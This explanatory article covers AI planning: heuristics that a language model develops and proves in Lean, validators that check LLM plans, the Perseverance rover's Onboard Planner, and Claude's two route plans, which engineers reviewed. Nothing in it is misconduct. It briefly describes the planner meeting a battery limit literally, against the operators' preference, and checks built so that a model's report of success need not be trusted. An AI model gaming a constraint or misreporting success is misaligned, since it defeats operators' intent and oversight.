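h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of other floors where somebody needs to get on or off. Suppose the lift is at floor 1 with one passenger who wants to go to floor 5. Two more are waiting at floor 3, one for floor 5 and one for floor 7. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 + 3 = 8, which is exactly the length of the shortest plan. It can be too low, because the lift sometimes has to visit a floor twice. But each action lowers it by at most 1, so it is never too high.

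The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. A separate controller rejects any submission that adds new assumptions or uses commands for skipping part of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model's report of success. With the resulting heuristics, the planner solved 348 of 1,170 problems, compared with 272 for Scorpion, one of the strongest conventional planners for finding shortest plans. Developing the heuristic and its proof cost about 17 dollars and took 70 minutes per domain, and the planner can reuse them without calling the model again.

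Each proof rests on assumptions about the problems, such as that no two blocks lie directly on the same block. The planner checks these assumptions before it starts, and it rejected three test problems that did not satisfy them. The checks also exposed a mistake in the 2023 competition's files. One problem listed a tile as free although a robot was standing on it, so another robot could have moved onto the same tile.

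Seipp, who worked on all of these heuristics, gave a talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. He argued that using a language model as the planner is rarely the best choice, because having it build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper and uses far less energy. His own results support this when many problems share one domain. For a single problem in a new domain, developing a heuristic may take more resources than it saves.

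### When a model proposes and a program checks

In the simplest combination, a language model proposes a plan and a validator checks it. In 2023 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues sent error messages from the validator VAL back to GPT-4 and let it try again, up to 15 times. GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary block-stacking problems this way, but only 5 of 50 disguised ones.

When a validator checks a language model's plans, a generalisation error becomes a search failure, and the user gets no plan instead of a wrong one. This is usually much safer, but it makes the validator's domain model more important. If the domain model omits the rule about disc sizes, VAL will accept the five-move solution from a language model just as it does from a planner.

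Mathematicians use the same arrangement for proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to check by reading. Lean's kernel checked them instead, and after several independent checks the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release.

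People still had to check that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, but they could do that by reading its statement and the definitions it uses. Those definitions determine what the theorem is about, whereas a PDDL file describes trucks, lifts or pipes that exist independently of the file, so the description can be wrong.

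## The Perseverance rover: a planner, a language model and the checks on both

A program called the Onboard Planner has run the schedule of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars since 5 October 2023, and in December 2025 Anthropic's language model Claude laid out the routes for two of the rover's drives. Perseverance landed in 2021 in Jezero Crater, which once held a lake, to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to arrive, so people on Earth send instructions for one or more Martian days at a time and find out later what happened.

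Before the planner took over, every activity had a fixed start time. Engineers allowed generous time for each activity so that one running late would rarely cancel the next. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover, whose activities finished more than 20 per cent early on average. The rover then stayed awake until the next start time, and an awake rover uses more power than its plutonium generator supplies.

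With the Onboard Planner, people still choose the activities, but they give each one a priority and a range of permitted times instead of a fixed start. The planner decides whether each activity fits, when it takes place, and when the rover sleeps and heats its equipment. Its task is narrower than a classical planner's because it doesn't have to work out which activities would reach a goal, but it does have to account for time, energy and temperature.

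### One pass through the list

The planner builds a schedule like this:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority that has no slot yet.
2. Start with its permitted times and remove those that conflict with other activities, power limits or conditions that the operators have set.
3. Work out the heating and waking time it needs, and check that the battery can supply the energy.
4. If a suitable time remains, put the activity there. Otherwise leave it out. Then go on to the next activity.

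Within one pass, the planner never moves or removes an activity that already has a slot. Computer scientists call such a method greedy. It can miss a schedule that would have fitted everything in. Suppose the rover can do one thing at a time, and each of three activities takes an hour:

| Activity, by priority | Permitted time | Greedy schedule | Schedule that fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Photograph a rock | 10:00 to 13:00 | 10:00 to 11:00 | 10:00 to 11:00 |
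| 2. Drive | 10:00 to 13:00 | 11:00 to 12:00 | 12:00 to 13:00 |
| 3. Measure the air | 10:00 to 12:00 | no slot left | 11:00 to 12:00 |

A planner that backtracks would move the drive to 12:00 and find room for the measurement. The greedy planner leaves the measurement out, which is a search failure. Operators could prevent this by giving the measurement the highest priority, but Gaines and colleagues point out that good priorities are hard to choose. Activities can end early, late or in failure, so the planner may work through the same list in many different situations.

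Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, says that this method makes the planner less complete but greatly reduces computation. The rover's main processor runs at 133 MHz and is shared by about 90 software tasks, some of them critical to the rover's safety. Ten activities can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a planner that backtracks may try many of them, as the one on Deep Space 1 sometimes did until its time ran out. The greedy planner tries only one order, and in its first year on Mars it needed an average of 6 seconds per schedule.

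The designers also limited how many activities the planner considers at once. Operators can send up to 100 activities, but most wait in a queue until others have finished. This saves time too, but the planner sometimes fills a slot that a waiting activity needed more.

These choices were reasonable for this rover. When an activity doesn't fit in the schedule, the scientists usually lose one observation, which they can request again, whereas a planner that occupied the processor for an hour could delay everything else. The same choices would be worse for a spacecraft with only one chance to photograph a comet.

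### Battery, heat and sleep

The planner's domain model mostly covers energy and temperature. It projects the battery's charge over the whole schedule and rejects any slot that would take the charge outside its limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour awake lowers the charge by 8 percentage points, an hour of driving lowers it by 20, and an hour of sleep raises it by 3. The battery starts at 65 per cent and must not fall below 40. An hour of photography followed directly by an hour of driving would leave 37 per cent, so the planner cannot use that slot for the drive. If the rover sleeps for an hour in between, it finishes with 40 per cent, which is allowed.

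Motors and many instruments have to be warm before the rover can use them, so the planner itself adds heating to the schedule, much as STRIPS added an action to satisfy a precondition. How long the heating takes depends on the time of day. For example, the motors might need 90 minutes of heating for a drive at 10:30 but only 30 minutes for one at 13:30. Two activities that use the same motors can share the heating, and some heaters can run while the rover sleeps.

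Temperatures change continuously, which would give the planner too many possible heating times to compare. It therefore divides the day into ten-minute intervals and treats the temperature within each as constant (Parjan and Gaines, *In OBP We Trust*). Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the planner, and several of the most serious problems in testing involved it.

### When activities run early or late

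A second program, the controller, carries out the schedule and checks about once a second whether anything should change. It can adjust timings without a new schedule. If the photographs are finished at 10:40 instead of 11:00 and the motors are already warm, it can start the drive at once. If the photographs take until 11:20, it delays the drive, and if the motors are colder than predicted, it extends the heating.

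For larger deviations, the controller has the planner make a new schedule. This happens when an activity fails, ends much too early or late, or has waited too long to start. The planner also makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, and revises it about once an hour while the rover is awake. Because scheduling takes time, the planner is not allowed to schedule anything new to start in the short period before the new schedule is ready.

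Operators can make one activity depend on another, and small differences in how they word the condition matter. Parjan and Gaines tested chains of four activities, A to D, in which each depended on the one before. In one test there was no time left for C. D was lost as well if it required C to have finished, but it went ahead if the condition also allowed for C having no slot. An operator who picks the wrong condition can therefore lose the rest of a day's work because one activity is missing.

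Another, less intuitive rule applies when activity B may run only if activity X is not on the schedule. If no X exists in the current or recent plans, the planner treats the condition as false and B does not run. This presumably guards against mistyped references, but operators have to know about it.

### How the team came to trust the planner

Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, describe the analysis that came before testing. They give a formula for how the planner's work grows with the number of activities n:

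work = a × n + b × n² + c × n³

The numbers a, b and c depend on factors such as the number of heating periods and time intervals the planner has to consider. If those factors stay the same, doubling the number of activities multiplies the work by at most eight. The number of possible orders grows far faster, increasing by a factor of about 670 billion when the number of activities goes from 10 to 20.

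The team also showed that scheduling always ends, because each part of the procedure takes a limited number of steps for any given input. To make this true, it replaced an iterative approximation with a table lookup. Reich and Chien class the argument as an informal method. The argument covers the algorithm but not the code, so a bug could still make the program hang, as happened with the deadlock on Deep Space 1 in 1999.

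Most of the testing took place in 2022, after the rover had spent a year on Mars. For the first version of the planner, the team covered 154 requirements with 32 sets of tests, each aimed at one ability such as heating or waking up. The team also converted plans that Perseverance had carried out between its 100th and 600th Martian days and ran them in simulation with the planner in charge. Testing exposed 57 problems. The team fixed some in the software and dealt with others by giving operators a new rule to follow.

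Because the team had real plans to test with, it dropped a set of randomised tests it had intended to run. Real plans are good evidence of how the planner behaves on ordinary days, but they are less likely than randomised tests to contain the rare combinations of values that caused trouble for the planner on Deep Space 1. Dropping the randomised tests may have been the weakest point in an otherwise thorough test campaign.

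The planner then took control in stages, which Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes:

- In the first trial on Mars, in 2023, it controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, with dummy activities that moved nothing.
- The second trial added sleep, heating and periods of radio contact, and in the third the planner ran a full Martian day of real work.
- From October 2023 it could shift, stretch and shorten activities but had to keep them in order.
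- Later it could also reorder them and add optional ones when time and energy allowed.

Some features the programmers built were never used, because their benefits did not justify the work of testing them and preparing the operators. The planner also has limited authority. It cannot change the periods of radio contact, and it starts the same kinds of command sequences that people used before. Lower-level software monitors power, temperature and battery charge, and can step in whether a mistake comes from the planner or from a person.

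### The record on Mars

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days. In that time the rover carried out over 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested, and drove more than 20 kilometres. The planner revised its schedule about 16 times a day on average. Reich and Chien give a range of 5 to 55 times a day.

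Gaines counts five incidents in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. The rover missed an activity in two of them, once because the planner failed to schedule it, partly for reasons other than the flaw, and once because the software rejected a plan file that had arrived by an unusual route. Waldram uses a wider definition that includes the new tools and procedures on Earth, and counts 25 incidents by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. None of these incidents forced the team to return to fixed start times, which it did only for planned interruptions, such as the weeks when the Sun blocks contact with Mars.

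The planner has also produced measurable benefits. It added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, mostly by starting drives earlier. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), an earlier talk with the same title, reports that 96 per cent of optional activities succeeded over more than 300 Martian days. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that idle time has fallen significantly.

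Nearly all of this information comes from people who built or operate the planner. Hundreds of their colleagues would know the number of plans and whether the team ever went back to the old method. The productivity gain is more open to question, because nobody can rerun the same days on Mars with fixed start times.

Waldram also describes an unintended side effect. The planner has to keep the battery's charge below 99.999 per cent, and the battery charges while the rover sleeps. When the charge nears this limit, the planner keeps the computer on to use up energy, which drains the battery more than letting resistors turn the surplus into heat. The planner satisfies the constraint exactly as written, but this is a minor goal error because the constraint omits the operators' preference for keeping the battery as full as possible.

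### Two routes from Claude

The Onboard Planner decides when the rover drives, but human rover planners choose the route. They study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

Claude produced the waypoints for the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the input as high-resolution images taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. From these, Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and laid out a continuous path. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

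Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built each route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a specialised language few people outside JPL would have used.

Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through the rover simulation they use every day and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the routes themselves and made minor changes. For example, where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route into smaller segments. JPL's announcement describes the routes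 as created without input from human route planners, which is true of the first draft but not quite of the edited version sent to the rover.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve their route-planning time. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports the estimate, and two drives are little evidence for it.

### Steering between the waypoints

Claude's waypoints left some of the steering to AutoNav, Perseverance's own navigation software, which takes pictures as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of nearby hazards and picks a path around them. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths ahead of the rover that AutoNav compared from moment to moment during the second drive. The Onboard Planner presumably controlled the timing, so three very different programs contributed to the same drive.

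AutoNav works within limits that people set. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that rover planners mark areas it must not enter and that it was originally limited to slopes of no more than 16 degrees. This limit and the density of rocks prevented all autonomous driving for two months in 2024, and the team later raised the limit. The paper puts the autonomous share of all driving at over 90 per cent. However, its breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover covered only about 75 per cent of the distance in the mode in which it steers around obstacles by itself, so the higher figure must use a broader definition of autonomous driving.

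The software can also lose track of the rover's movement. It compares successive images to measure how far the rover has travelled and how much its wheels have slipped, and succeeds 99.83 per cent of the time. But 42 per cent of the failures happened on one 75-metre stretch where the ground had too few features to compare, so the average success rate is a poor guide to how the software will perform on unusual ground.

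Some hazards are invisible from orbit and from the rover. On the way out of the crater, the human planners chose a slope that looked easy because its gradient was moderate and its surface resembled others the rovers had crossed. The soil was so loose that drive after drive stopped early. Claude could have made the same mistake with the same images, and a simulation would have caught it only if it modeled the soil correctly.

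### Proof beforehand, checks afterwards

| | Onboard Planner | Claude's routes |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Activities, priorities, permitted times and conditions; models of the battery and heating | Orbital images, slope data, and data and experience from earlier drives |
| What people can show in advance | Scheduling always ends, and its work grows at a known rate | Nothing comparable about a route Claude has yet to write |
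| Checks on each result | The controller tests the conditions for each activity; other software guards power and temperature | Engineers review the route and simulate it; AutoNav avoids obstacles on the way |
| Record by December 2025 | More than 400 plans | Two drives |

The planner produces a new schedule about 16 times a day, and the rover acts on each one before anyone on Earth has seen it. The team therefore had to establish beforehand that the planner would behave acceptably even in situations nobody had listed. Engineers reviewed Claude's routes before the rover drove them, so they could judge each route individually and didn't need such guarantees about Claude. This follows the pattern in which a language model proposes and something else checks, though here people did part of the checking.

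This arrangement worked well, but it depends on the checkers knowing something the model does not. The one correction Anthropic describes came from ground-level photographs. If the engineers had looked only at the images Claude used, they might not have changed the corridor. If route planning becomes twice as fast and the mission uses the time for more drives, reviewers may also give each route less attention.

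Two successful drives show that a language model can write usable routes in the rover's command language, and that those routes can pass the mission's normal checks. They give very little evidence of how often Claude's routes would fail. A method that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. The drives also tested Claude together with the engineers' edits and AutoNav, either of which could have made up for flaws in a route. A more informative test would be to have Claude and human planners plan many routes over the same terrain, and count how often reviewers who weren't told who planned each route had to change it.

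The rover estimates its position partly by adding up its movements, so errors accumulate over long drives. In 2026 it gained software that corrects them by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The software runs on a fast commercial processor whose memory has begun to fail, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed with a memory error, the next two gave identical answers, and the rover accepted the result.

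Perseverance broke the distance record for driving on another world in October 2026, at 45.22 kilometres, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. In *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*, Paul (2026) describes AutoNav as finding its way between waypoints that people on Earth choose. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, published the same month, Verma (2026) wrote that the team was still exploring how generative AI could propose ways to steer AutoNav. Ten months after the two drives whose routes Claude planned, route planning by a language model was apparently still an experiment, while the Onboard Planner had been in routine use for three years.
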